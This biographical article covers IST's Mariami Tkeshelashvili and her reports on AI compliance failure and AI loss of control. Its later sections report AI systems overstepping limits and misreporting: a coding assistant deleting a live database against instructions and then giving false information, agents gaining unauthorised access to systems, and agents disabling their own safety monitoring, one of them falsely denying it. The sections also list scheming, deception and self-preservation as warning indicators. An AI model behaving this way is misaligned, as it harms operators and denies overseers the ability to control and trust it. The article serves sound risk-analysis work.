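# Mariami Tkeshelashvili: career and work on AI security at the Institute for Security and Technology

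## Education, earlier posts and positions at the Institute

Mariami Tkeshelashvili is Director for Artificial Intelligence Security Policy at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US non-profit think tank that brings technologists and policymakers together on security problems. She leads its AI Risk Reduction Initiative, a project on the risks of advanced AI models and ways to reduce them. Her publications there include reports on how organisations break the rules that govern AI, a report on what happens when operators lose control of an AI system, and a survey of US national security practitioners.

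She had the title of Director by July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security*, a September 2026 survey report by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, still lists her as Director.

### Studies and work on Eurasia

Most of what is public about her life before she joined the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) comes from its staff biography, *Mariami Tkeshelashvili*. The biography orders her posts with phrases such as "earlier in her career" and "prior to joining IST", but gives no years.

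Her first degree was a bachelor's in social and political sciences, with a concentration in Eurasia and the Middle East. IST does not name the university. She also twice won EU-funded scholarships, which supported her research in Germany and Czechia on Russia, NATO, great power competition and international security. It is unclear whether she did the research as part of her first degree or after it.

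Her early jobs covered similar subjects. According to IST, she supported work to help governments across Eurasia build the skills and procedures they need in security and economic policy, crisis management, electoral integrity and media literacy. IST names neither her employers nor the countries, so she may have worked for an international organisation, a charity, a contractor or a government.

As of July 2026, IST credits her with more than a decade of experience in international security and global governance, which puts the start of her career in 2016 or earlier. Her first dated work on AI is from December 2024. She therefore probably spent much of the decade on the Eurasian work, although IST may also be counting years of study.

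### Johns Hopkins and CEPA

Technology first appears in her biography with her master's degree from the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS), where she concentrated in technology and innovation.

While she was a student at SAIS, she worked at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank on relations between Europe and the United States. CEPA's profile, *Mariami Tkeshelashvili*, describes her as an intern with its Digital Innovation Initiative. The IST biography says more broadly that she "focused on transatlantic technology policy" at CEPA, which a reader could easily take to mean a staff position. CEPA's profile lists no articles, and none from that time seems to be online under her name.

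After CEPA, Tkeshelashvili held a fellowship at the Johns Hopkins University Emerging Technologies Initiative, where she analysed what AI, quantum computing and biotechnology mean for national security. This is the first of her posts in which AI appears among her subjects. She also helped to manage the Trilateral Technology Leaders Program, which IST says the White House launched.

Tkeshelashvili changed fields gradually before she joined IST. Her early work was on Eurasia and its governments. At CEPA she still worked on relations between allies, but with a focus on digital policy, and at Johns Hopkins she worked on the technologies themselves and their effects on security. IST now lists her areas of expertise as national security, AI security, the geopolitics of AI, strategic foresight and AI partnerships, and does not include Eurasia.

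### The Institute for Security and Technology

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) was working on AI well before Tkeshelashvili arrived. Its overview *IST's Efforts in an Age of AI* lists its first steps as a roundtable with leading developers and a workshop on the effects of AI on society, both in 2017. In 2018 it began a joint project on AI, international security and warfare with the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. It then worked on AI in nuclear command systems, on cybersecurity and on access to AI models.

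The institute describes its research as resting on three pillars:

- **Future of Digital Security** covers the risks that come with society's dependence on digital technology.
- **Geopolitics of Technology** deals with the effects of new technologies on the balance of power between states, and on relations between governments and industry.
- **Innovation and Catastrophic Risk** is about threats from technology to the existence of society.

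The September 2026 survey report still used that scheme. By 1 December 2026, when IST published *Giving Tuesday 2026* (2026), its website menu instead grouped projects under a Perry-Shultz Center for Technology & Strategic Stability, a Center for Advancing Cybersecurity, and a group for artificial intelligence. The AI group includes the AI Risk Reduction Initiative, a project on export controls for AI chips, and one on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI.

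Under IST's Intellectual Independence Policy, Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors are solely responsible for the survey report's analysis and recommendations. Neither IST nor its funders determine the conclusions, and they do not necessarily endorse them. Her IST reports are therefore stronger evidence of what she and her co-authors think than of the institute's position.

### The project she took over

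The AI Risk Reduction Initiative began as the AI Foundation Model Access Initiative, which had a narrower focus. A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. In 2023, developers disagreed about how much of these models to release. Meta offered its LLaMA model to selected researchers that February, and about a week later the model and its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) leaked online.

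Zoë Brammer wrote *How Does Access Impact Risk?* for IST, which dates the paper to 13 December 2023. She argued that "open" and "closed" are too crude as labels for AI models and replaced them with seven levels of access. At Level 0 a model is fully closed, and at Level 1 the developer publishes a paper about it. Levels 2 and 3 let outsiders use the model through a programming interface. Levels 4 and 5 allow gated and ungated downloads, respectively, and Level 6 is fully open.

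Brammer then set these levels against six categories of risk and judged how each risk changes as access widens.

| Risk category | Meaning | As access widens |
|---|---|---|
| Fueling a race to the bottom | Developers cut corners on safety, security and ethics to reach the market first | Rises at the highest levels, if one assumes that the winner takes all |
| Malicious use | People use AI for fraud, disinformation, repression or attacks on infrastructure | Rises |
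| Capability overhang | Models turn out to have abilities that their developers did not foresee | Rises |
| Compliance failure | Developers or users fail to meet the laws, standards or policies that govern AI | Rises |
| Taking the human out of the loop | People drop out of decisions that AI systems then make | Rises |
| Reinforcing bias | Biased data or design entrenches existing prejudice and inequality | Fluctuates |

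These are expert judgements, and nobody measured the risks. Brammer drew on research by IST staff, interviews, a survey and closed meetings of a working group over about six months. Where there was no literature to draw on, she relied on the group's collective opinion and promised to flag where she did so. She called the conclusions preliminary. She also described benefits of wider access, including faster innovation and more outside testing for weaknesses.

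The working group, made up of outside experts who advise IST, is the longest-lasting part of the project. Brammer thanked fifteen members by name, including Markus Anderljung, Sébastien Krier and Elizabeth Seger. Others could not be named openly, and members did not necessarily agree with everything in the report. By March 2025 IST counted 20 members, from AI labs, the wider technology industry, policymaking and research.

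The money came from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which funds work on AI and data science. Brammer acknowledged its support in December 2023, and IST formally announced it two months later in *Announcing New Philanthropic Support for IST's AI Foundation Model Access Initiative* (2024). The foundation renewed its support in March 2025. IST did not publish the size of either grant.

Brammer's six categories became something like a work plan. In June 2024 Louie Kangeter published a report for IST on malicious use, which placed safeguards at the different stages of an AI model's life. Compliance failure came next and was Tkeshelashvili's first subject. She and Tiffany Saade published *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 1* in December 2024. IST chose "taking humans out of the loop" for the following phase, with particular attention to AI agents, which act on a user's behalf with little supervision.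 Tkeshelashvili therefore inherited the list of risks, the funder and the working group, and her own contributions to the project begin with the compliance reports.

### From Senior Associate to Director

IST does not give her start date in her biography or in the posts that mention her. The earliest dated pages that show her there are from December 2024. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2024), an interview published on 17 December about the compliance report, introduced her as Senior Associate for Artificial Intelligence Security Policy. The report compares eleven historical cases and drew on the working group, so she had presumably been at IST for some months by then.

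Two days after the interview, the SAIS podcast The Looking Glass released *Developing AI Compliance* (2024), an episode with her as the guest. The podcast described her as leading the AI Foundation Model Access Initiative, the project's old name, although IST had already referred to an "AI Risk Reduction" working group in its interview. She therefore seems to have taken over the project at roughly the time it was renamed, but no announcement gives a date for either change.

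Her later titles can be narrowed down further:

- On 18 March 2025 she was still a Senior Associate, and also lead of the working group, in IST's post *Patrick J. McGovern Foundation Renews Commitment to Supporting IST's AI Risk Reduction Efforts* (2025).
- On 14 October 2025 she was Deputy Director, in *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025).
- In March 2026 IST's page for the *AI Risk Reduction Initiative* still had her as Deputy Director.
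- By July 2026 the *AI Risk Reduction Initiative Team* page had her as Director.

Tkeshelashvili was promoted twice in about sixteen months, and all her titles included AI security policy. Her team, as listed in July 2026, has four members: Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive; Steven Kelly, its president for technology and strategic stability; Tkeshelashvili; and Ritika Verma, an associate for AI security policy.

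Her remit has grown beyond the initiative's original question about access. By December 2025, IST had reported in *Putting Research into Policy Action* (2025) that the initiative was collaborating with South Korea's AI Safety Institute. The larger addition was the AI Risk Barometer, a survey project that IST started in October 2025 with support from the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. At the launch, Tkeshelashvili explained the project by saying that national security leaders and AI researchers "aren't speaking the same language" about the risks. She wanted to give policymakers evidence on those risks and on rules that would lower them without stifling innovation.

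The project's name goes back to the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to estimate the odds that the first atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere. IST wanted a comparable figure for the risk of AI catastrophe that national security professionals expect and the risk they would accept. It presented the results at a launch event, *AI and the Future of National Security*, on 2 September 2026. The survey had 111 respondents and, according to a speaker from the Forecasting Research Institute in IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, seventy questions. Tkeshelashvili's three co-authors were Verma and two staff members of the Forecasting Research Institute, Bridget Williams and Rebecca Ceppas de Castro.

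In their foreword, Reiner and the retired US Air Force general Jack Shanahan highlighted the central result, that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they personally find acceptable. The foreword also presents the number of respondents as a guard against bias, but a sample of this size can still be skewed by whom IST invited and who chose to answer. The same speaker from the Forecasting Research Institute stressed how experienced the group was and how much her own organisation had struggled to reach such people before.

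In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, Tkeshelashvili pointed out that recent cybersecurity incidents, in which developers lost control of frontier models, all happened after the survey closed. She was sure these incidents would have influenced the answers, and offered the findings as a baseline for later work.

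## The reports on compliance failure, 2024 to 2025

Tkeshelashvili wrote both parts of *Navigating AI Compliance* with Tiffany Saade, who had already co-written an IST report on AI in cybersecurity. Part 1 covers past compliance failures in other industries and their lessons for AI. It came out on 11 December 2024, according to The Looking Glass. Part 2, published in March 2025, lists measures that could prevent such failures in AI.

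It is hard to tell which co-author wrote which part. In IST's December 2024 interview, Tkeshelashvili mostly uses "we" when discussing the research but "I" for the survey of AI rules, so the survey may be mainly her work.

### Eleven failures in other industries

Tkeshelashvili and Saade studied eleven cases from industries they considered close to AI. The oldest are the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island (1979) and Chernobyl (1986) and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger (1986). Four are corporate scandals or collapses: Lehman Brothers (2008), Cambridge Analytica (2018), Theranos (2018) and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX (2022). The others are the Boeing 737 MAX crashes (2018 and 2019), the implosion of the Titan submersible (2023, though their appendix gives 2022), the data breach at the genetic testing firm 23andMe (2023) and the CrowdStrike outage (2024), in which a faulty security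 update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. They treated the Titan, 23andMe and CrowdStrike cases as still under inquiry and described the failures in them only as possible.

For AI itself, they used databases of AI incidents, AI lawsuits and European privacy fines, among others. They also held over 20 interviews with engineers, lawyers, compliance officers, AI lab staff and others, and IST held two closed discussions.

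From the cases they derived three categories of failure:

- An institutional failure occurs when executives lack the commitment to create a culture of compliance, establish the necessary policies or organise the institution so that compliance can succeed. Foreseeable failures follow.
- A procedural failure is a mismatch between an institution's established policies and the internal procedures and staff training that people need in order to follow them.
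- A performance failure occurs when an employee does not follow an established process, or an automated system does not perform as intended, and the result is undesirable.

The categories overlap, as Tkeshelashvili and Saade acknowledge. They list Three Mile Island, a partial nuclear meltdown with an estimated clean-up cost of $973 million, as both a procedural and a performance failure. They attribute it to design flaws, equipment malfunction, human errors and communication breakdowns, but do not assign each cause to a category. The equipment malfunction best fits the definition of a performance failure, while the design flaws fit neither definition well. The human errors and communication breakdowns could fit either category. For example, an operator's error was a performance failure if the operator ignored a sound procedure, but a procedural failure if training had not equipped the operator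 to follow the plant's policies.

They give Chernobyl as an example of procedural failure, but one of the causes they name, an inadequate safety culture, sounds more like an institutional failure. Their AI examples overlap in the same way. They class the release of a poorly tested model as procedural and cutting corners to reach the market first as institutional, but a company may skip tests because it is in a hurry. The categories are therefore better for asking what went wrong in a particular case than for counting how often each type of failure occurs.

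IST asked Tkeshelashvili what Lehman Brothers and Theranos have to do with AI. She replied that Lehman's culture rewarded risky investments, its executives concentrated on gains and regulators failed in their oversight. AI builders may also feel pressure to put production ahead of safety, and she thinks risk policies and a culture of compliance can protect against that. Theranos had not properly tested or validated its blood-testing technology, and she thinks proper testing and quality assurance can protect AI developers from a similar failure.

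The authors draw more specific lessons from two other cases. OceanGate, the company behind the Titan, never put the submersible through the standard outside safety review, and they recommend that AI builders bring in credible outside evaluators. They use the CrowdStrike outage to compare open and closed systems. Microsoft gives trusted outside companies access to the core of Windows, which is why CrowdStrike's faulty update could crash so many computers. Apple's macOS does not allow this access, but its users have less freedom to customise their systems. This trade-off resembles the question about open and closed AI models that the initiative began with.

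### What counts as a failure

The United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI, so Tkeshelashvili and Saade had to settle which rules an AI company can break. They identify five sources of AI governance:

- Laws and regulations include those written for AI, such as the EU AI Act, and older ones that also apply to it, such as the US Fair Housing Act and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR.
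- Guidance consists of non-binding recommendations, usually from governments. An example is the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
- Norms are evolving principles that typically come from international organisations or meetings, such as the OECD's AI principles.
- Standards come from specialised bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The number related to AI grew from 14 in 2020 to 117 in June 2024.
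- Organisational policies are a company's internal rules, which are often confidential. The authors also include voluntary commitments here, along with public documents such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

They define compliance failure as a failure to align with existing laws, government guidance, globally accepted norms, standards, voluntary commitments or organisational policies, public or confidential, that focus on responsible AI governance. It can range from a minor oversight to a severe violation. Brammer's definition covered only safety procedures, verification mechanisms and legal requirements.

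The reports identify two recurring problems in recent AI disputes, privacy and bias. Clearview AI collected more than three billion faceprints for its facial recognition tools and was fined about $110 million in Europe. The tutoring company iTutor programmed its hiring software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and the software rejected more than 200 applicants on that basis. In 2023, iTutor settled a lawsuit brought by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

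The report also describes three groups of actors. Regulators create the rules, builders develop the models, and users are everyone else who deploys or uses them. It attributes compliance failure to a breakdown between these groups. Regulators may write impractical rules that builders work around, users may circumvent safeguards, or builders may implement safeguards so poorly that even careful users get no protection. The report adds a case in which builders and users both follow the rules, but harm results because the regulators did not understand the technology. This case does not fit the report's own definition of compliance failure, since nobody has broken a rule, and is better described as a failure of regulation.

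They expected three difficulties for compliance in AI. First, "safety" has no clear meaning in AI, though it usually does in regulated industries such as finance and healthcare, so companies may deploy models in a grey area or avoid using them. Second, without interpretability (the ability to see how a model arrives at its outputs), regulators will struggle to design rules that last, and fear may lead them to write bad ones. Third, AI agents make it harder to decide who is liable for harm, because interactions among many agents weaken the connection between what the original deployer intended and what happens. They called the agents of 2024 rudimentary but warned that agents could become a source of serious harm.

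### The 39 strategies

*Navigating AI Compliance, Part 2* (Tkeshelashvili and Saade, 2025) proposes 39 strategies against compliance failure, 22 technical and 17 policy-related. Tkeshelashvili and Saade developed the strategies with the working group and drew on existing frameworks, including the EU AI Act and NIST's framework. They took the arrangement of the strategies from an earlier IST report on malicious use.

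*A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction* (Kangeter, 2024) divided the life of an AI model into seven stages. The working group had distinguished "upstream" measures, which developers take while they build and train a model, from "downstream" ones, which apply once others can use it. Kangeter argued that a safeguard has to fit a specific stage to work. For instance, it is difficult to restrict what people do with an openly available model, so for these models he suggested concentrating on upstream measures, such as responsible data collection and adversarial testing before release.

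Tkeshelashvili had worked on this report too. Kangeter thanks her as a contributor, and on 17 June 2024 she moderated a panel about it, with him among the speakers. IST's event page, *AI Risk Busters*, lists her as a Senior Associate, so she was at IST by June 2024, half a year before the first compliance report.

| Stage | Number of strategies | Intended for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection and preprocessing | 4 | Builders | Publish a "data card" that documents the sources of the training data |
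| Model architecture | 6 | Builders | Set up a compliance team with members from legal, engineering, security and other departments |
| Model training and evaluation | 9 | Builders | Offer rewards to people who find and report weaknesses |
| Model deployment | 5 | Builders and users | Document and escalate incidents, including successful attempts to get around a model's safeguards |
| Model application | 3 | Builders and users | Require human oversight of high-risk uses |
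| User interaction | 5 | Builders and users | Let people opt out of automated decisions and deal with a human |
| Ongoing monitoring and maintenance | 7 | Builders and users | Decide in advance when to shut a system down, and how to verify the shutdown |

The stages overlap more in practice than they appear to in the table. The compliance team, the security programme and staff training continue through all the later stages. Privacy-preserving technologies are listed under both data collection and training, and watermarking under both training and user interaction, so there are fewer than 39 distinct strategies.

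The authors recommend choosing measures in proportion to the risk, with more for healthcare or national security than for entertainment, and do not expect any organisation to adopt the whole list. No combination of measures removes all risk, they write, and AI has only a short track record to guide the design of controls. They also caution that an unintended consequence is not always a compliance failure, which makes their position clearer than in Part 1. They say which types of failure a strategy addresses, but do not estimate how much it would reduce the risk.

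Part 2 also makes a business case for compliance. Tkeshelashvili and Saade expect it to reduce the risk of fines and lawsuits, give companies an advantage over competitors, open up government contracts, and attract staff, loyal customers and investors. The evidence for these benefits is uneven. It is concrete for fines, as just four GDPR penalties in December 2024 totalled about a quarter of a billion euros. For competitive advantage, they rely on the consultancy Bain, which reported that organisations with an effective approach to responsible AI had twice the profit impact from AI of those without one. This is a correlation, and well-managed companies may be better at both responsible AI and making a profit from AI. The claim about recruitment is based on the experience of working group members. There are also no figures for what the strategies cost, so nobody can calculate the return on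 investment.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

The eleven cases are a poor basis for general claims about why organisations fail. Tkeshelashvili told IST that she and Saade chose some because they are well documented and familiar, and more recent ones because they allow parallels with current technology. All eleven ended badly, and without a comparison group of organisations that avoided disaster, they cannot show whether, for example, a culture of risk-taking is more common in organisations that fail than in others.

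In its discussion of Lehman Brothers, the report quotes a Harvard Business School study that describes the bank's approach as "a high leverage business model employed by many investment banks". If many banks had the same model, it cannot by itself explain why Lehman in particular went bankrupt.

In Part 1 they say they are cautious about explicit predictions, and they open Part 2 by writing that past trends "do not wholly dictate the future of AI". They also say that studying past and current failures lets them build a "predictive model" of where AI might go wrong, but eleven hand-picked cases cannot support such a model.

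The cases are more convincing as examples of how a specific safeguard can fail. The US aviation regulator, for example, left too much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing. That is a reason to be wary of letting AI developers certify their own models, even if the same arrangement worked elsewhere.

Another weakness is that the definition of compliance failure includes voluntary commitments, so a company that promises a great deal has more ways to fail than one that promises nothing. The definition also includes confidential policies, and outsiders usually cannot know when a company has broken those. The report justifies its broad definition by the lack of a federal AI law, and one of its examples shows that non-binding norms can matter. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center cited the OECD's AI principles in a complaint about HireVue, whose software analysed the faces and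 voices of job applicants. HireVue announced in 2021 that it would stop relying on facial analysis.

### Changes in the rules since

Part 1 includes a table of new state AI laws, one of which, Colorado's SB 205, never came into force. It would have required developers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, starting on 1 February 2026. The state legislature first postponed it to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

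The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to technology that materially influences decisions about individuals in areas such as jobs, housing and loans. Companies will have to tell consumers when they use such technology, and people can ask for human review of a decision that goes against them, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The law no longer contains a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as the law firm DLA Piper notes in *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

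Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, points out that California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. With some exceptions, they require businesses to offer an opt-out or an appeal to a human. Tkeshelashvili and Saade recommended explanations, appeals and opt-outs in Part 2, so a company that followed their advice would be better prepared for both sets of rules.

The federal guidance changed sooner. Part 1 mentions frameworks that agencies published under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, about two months before Part 2 came out. Part 2 still cites the order as a source for one of its privacy measures and does not mention the revocation. NIST's framework dates from January 2023, before the order, and did not depend on it.

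The five types of governance have aged better than the individual examples. Tkeshelashvili said in the interview that she had chosen not to cover every framework and had defined the types to help readers keep track of new rules.

### Use of the reports

Besides the interview, Tkeshelashvili discussed the historical cases and their lessons for AI in her episode of The Looking Glass. No outside organisation seems to have published a critique of the reports or an account of using them.

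IST used both parts in March 2025 in its comments on NIST's draft guidelines for preventing the misuse of AI models. Steven Kelly, then IST's Chief Trust Officer, signed the letter, which IST published as *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). He repeated Part 2's business case and Part 1's warning about liability for agents. He also asked NIST to reconsider its version of the AI lifecycle, which came from the OECD and had overlapping stages. He recommended Kangeter's seven stages as a better basis for targeted measures.

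In the letter, Kelly went further than the compliance reports by suggesting that NIST treat an AI model as a possible insider threat, because a capable agent might act outside its intended scope and even work with other agents to get around controls. Tkeshelashvili's later work on loss of control deals with the same danger.

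## Crisis exercises and the loss-of-control report, 2025 to 2026

In April 2025 the working group that advises the AI Risk Reduction Initiative urged IST to study AI loss of control, in which an AI system departs from its authorised limits and its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the result. IST had planned to study next the risk of "taking humans out of the loop", one of Brammer's six. The two subjects overlap because people can lose control of a system if they stop supervising it, but loss of control also covers systems that evade or resist supervision.

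Working group members thought AI labs and researchers were already discussing this risk in detail, while policymakers lacked a general awareness of it. IST tested that impression with two tabletop exercises, in which participants act out their response to an invented crisis.

### The tabletop exercises

Tkeshelashvili hosted the first exercise on 8 April 2025 with Jennifer Tang, who had co-written the Institute for Security and Technology's 2024 report on AI in cybersecurity. It took place alongside the Emerging Technologies Symposium of SAIS, where Tkeshelashvili had earned her master's degree. She and Tang described it a month later in the institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025). The symposium drew people from government, industry, universities and think tanks, but the two hosts do not say how many of them joined the exercise.

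Participants first learned about IST's research on AI risks, then received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI lab. The scenario later added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possibility that China had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Some participants played US bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and others played foreign actors such as China. Participants had to decide how far to trust the intelligence, how to contain the problem, and which responses would be proportionate and legal.

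Tkeshelashvili and Tang concluded that current models of crisis response may not be equipped for the speed and ambiguity of AI-driven threats. One attendee, Peter Huang, told them there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events, and doubted that anyone could write a comprehensive one.

The second exercise took place in June 2025, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). IST does not seem to have published an account of who took part.

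In its February 2026 report, IST said the lesson of the exercises was that people misunderstand the consequences of losing control of AI. By August 2026, it said instead that the lesson was that monitoring and response lag well behind what AI models can do. The published account of the April exercise best supports the original conclusion about crisis response. IST has not published a comparison of how researchers and policymakers handled the same scenario, which it would need to show a gap between the two groups. The April scenario also combined a loss of control with foreign interference and a Chinese breakthrough, so participants may have struggled with the combination more than with the AI incident itself.

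### The loss-of-control report

On 19 February 2026 IST released the report that came out of this work, *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026). It proposes a list of warning signs and a scale for judging how serious they are. Ritika Verma has a background in cybersecurity. Kelly retired from the FBI and had been senior director for cybersecurity and emerging technology on the staff of the US National Security Council. The report uses a method from intelligence agencies, which fits Kelly's experience, but it does not identify each author's contribution.

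Their main source was four closed discussions with the working group between April and October 2025. They also interviewed AI researchers and engineers and used the two exercises. They thank twelve experts by name, including Saade, Buck Shlegeris and Fabien Roger. Shlegeris and Roger had co-written a 2023 paper on keeping AI systems safe even if the systems try to subvert controls. Because the discussions were private, readers cannot check how far the working group agreed on the indicators or the levels.

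The report covers general-purpose AI, mainly large language models and the agents built on them. The authors set AGI aside because researchers disagree about what it is. Even so, much of their background chapter is about machines more intelligent than people, from the mathematician I. J. Good's predictions in 1965 to Geoffrey Hinton's recent warnings. They mention AI in nuclear command only as one of IST's earlier subjects.

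The report explains loss of control with a thought experiment about the Soviet Union. Citizens gradually gave up property and free speech to the party, losing control *to* the political system. Later, nobody fully had control *of* the system either, and its leaders maintained it mainly for its own sake. Similarly, people could hand over more and more decisions to AI, or an AI system could bypass its safeguards. The example recalls Tkeshelashvili's earlier research on Russia, although the report does not say whose idea it was.

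The authors also argue that even a five percent probability of the worst case should be enough to make loss of control a priority for national, human and economic security. They do not claim that the probability is five percent or specify a time period for it. If the worst case is a catastrophe for humanity, few people would accept a five percent chance of it, so the disagreement is over whether the chance is close to that high. The argument does not settle that question or show how much a government should spend on this risk compared with others.

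The report cites the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bipartisan bill of September 2025, as a sign that policymakers have begun to take the risk seriously. However, the bill defines a loss-of-control scenario much more broadly than IST does. An AI system that behaves contrary to human instructions could meet the bill's definition even if the operator can easily stop it, while IST's definition requires that the operator has lost that ability.

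### The method and the seven indicators

US intelligence agencies developed a method called indications and warning during the Cold War to anticipate threats such as missile launches and troop deployments. Analysts list the signs of a coming threat, watch for them and warn decision-makers. An indicator is a behaviour that would signal danger in theory, and an indication is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count evidence from both laboratory experiments and real use as indications.

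The method does not transfer perfectly to AI. The US military defines both terms by what they reveal about an adversary, but an AI system may have no hostile intention, so the authors define their indicators as behaviours. A harder problem is that there was no confirmed case of AI loss of control to study. Analysts can learn from past wars and cyberattacks which preparations usually come before an attack, but nobody could say how often the AI indicators lead to loss of control.

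The authors propose seven indicators and illustrate them with eleven sets of cases, three of which they assign to more than one indicator.

| Indicator | Meaning | Sets of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | The system covertly pursues the wrong goals while it appears to follow the right ones | 4 |
| Manipulation | It exploits vulnerable users or situations with weak oversight | 1 |
| Deception | It systematically creates false beliefs, through false statements or omissions | 3 |
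| Self-preserving behaviour | It avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | 4 |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | It seeks access, permissions, data or human help beyond its limits | 0 |
| Goal misgeneralisation | It competently pursues an unintended goal that looked correct in training | 2 |
| Model and behaviour drift | It gradually becomes less truthful or less compliant with safety rules | 1 |

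Working group members were especially worried that many copies of a model might coordinate misleading answers or hide their abilities during tests.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments and evaluations. In the clearest incident from real use, in 2025, an AI coding assistant deleted a live database against explicit instructions and then gave its operator false information. Some of the other cases fit their labels less well. For instance, the authors treat security flaws in AI-written code as goal misgeneralisation, but they also explain that models pick up such flaws from the code they learn from, which need not involve pursuing an unintended goal.

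They write that all seven indicators have already appeared, but they assign no case to unauthorised resource acquisition. Some of their cases arguably fit it. In a blog post on the day of publication, Tkeshelashvili wrote more cautiously that "some of them" had appeared.

The authors also state that "hard evidence of AI's LOC potential does not yet exist", where LOC stands for loss of control. This seems to contradict the claim about the indicators, unless the indicators are behaviour that might lead to loss of control and the quotation is about loss of control itself. On that reading, there is no hard evidence yet that the behaviour leads to loss of control, and more examples of deception in experiments would not provide it.

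The report pays particular attention to poorer and conflict-affected countries, where governments may lack the staff and institutions to notice that a system is failing. In one hypothetical example, an AI system that distributes humanitarian aid might learn to maximise delivery speed and neglect people who are hard to reach, and this could go unnoticed for a long time.

### The warning levels

The authors modelled their colour-coded scale on existing warning systems, such as the United Kingdom's terrorism threat levels. It has a baseline and five levels above it.

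| Level | Name and colour | Main criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline (white) | No signs in research, testing or production |
| 1 | Low (green) | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Medium (yellow) | Isolated incidents in production, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | High (orange) | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system; signs that grow more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
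| 4 | Severe (red) | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; behaviour that actively undermines safety mechanisms |
| 5 | Emergency (black) | Control mechanisms fail, corrections do not work and harm occurs at scale |

In a passage of the report headed "Where might we be today?", the authors take no formal position because they consider the question beyond the scope of their research. Instead, they describe three limits of any such scale. Future systems may fail in ways nobody has foreseen, systems may already be in wide use by the time they reach Level 4, and AI may act too fast for people to respond.

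The deleted database, one of their own cases, is also hard to place on the scale. They describe it as an isolated event that people quickly contained, which suggests Level 2, but they also find three indicators in it, along with concealment and a loss of data, and these are criteria for Level 4. The scale combines features of a single incident, such as the number of indicators, with features of the whole industry, such as how widespread incidents are. They join many of the criteria with "and/or", so it is unclear whether meeting one is enough.

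In the interview that the Institute for Security and Technology published with the report, Verma offered a simpler test that distinguishes Level 3 from Level 4 by whether people can still reverse the situation. By that test, the database incident stays below Level 4 because the operator could still recover. The report's chart includes a threshold beyond which nobody can restore a system without destructive measures, but the report does not list reversibility among the criteria for either level. Verma's test also changes what the scale measures, because the definition of loss of control includes the inability to reverse the result. Level 4 would then mark the point at which control is being lost, and only the lower levels would serve as a warning.

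*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and three colleagues at Apollo Research, makes this question more central. It distinguishes deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control, based on how badly an event affects people and how hard the harm is to stop. IST's scale can register worrying behaviour before it does any harm, which makes it more useful for early warning but harder to apply consistently.

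In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology applied the scale to real incidents and placed three groups of them at Level 2. OpenAI models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic's Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during evaluations, and agents from both developers had taken unsanctioned actions in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Tkeshelashvili's part in this analysis is unclear.

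IST chose Level 2 because the incidents had moved beyond the test environment and shared one indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition. It also found two more indicators, deception and manipulation, in the most serious of the UK cases. The report lists three indicators in a single case as a criterion for Level 4, and similar incidents across different deployments as a criterion for Level 3. IST therefore chose a lower level than the report's wording suggests.

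### An example from October 2026

OpenAI's disclosure of two more incidents in October 2026 raises the same problem. The placement that follows is an illustration and does not come from Tkeshelashvili or IST.

According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), two agents weakened OpenAI's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, adds that the agents ran on different models. OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

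The agents were doing internal coding work, so Level 1 seems too low. Level 1 would fit only if "production" means products that customers use, but the report does not define the term. If the two incidents were isolated, they belong at Level 2.

The other cases suggest a pattern, which points to Level 3. The false denial also points to Level 3 if the agent that made it showed both deception and scheming. Level 4 is also arguable, because the agents undermined a safety mechanism and the denial may have been strategic concealment. OpenAI does not know why the agent made the denial, so it is unclear whether it was strategic.

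Level 3 fits best overall. There were several similar incidents, but ABC News mentions no resulting harm, and OpenAI was still able to investigate and work on stronger monitoring. IST might well choose Level 2 if it followed its practice from August.

### Her own views

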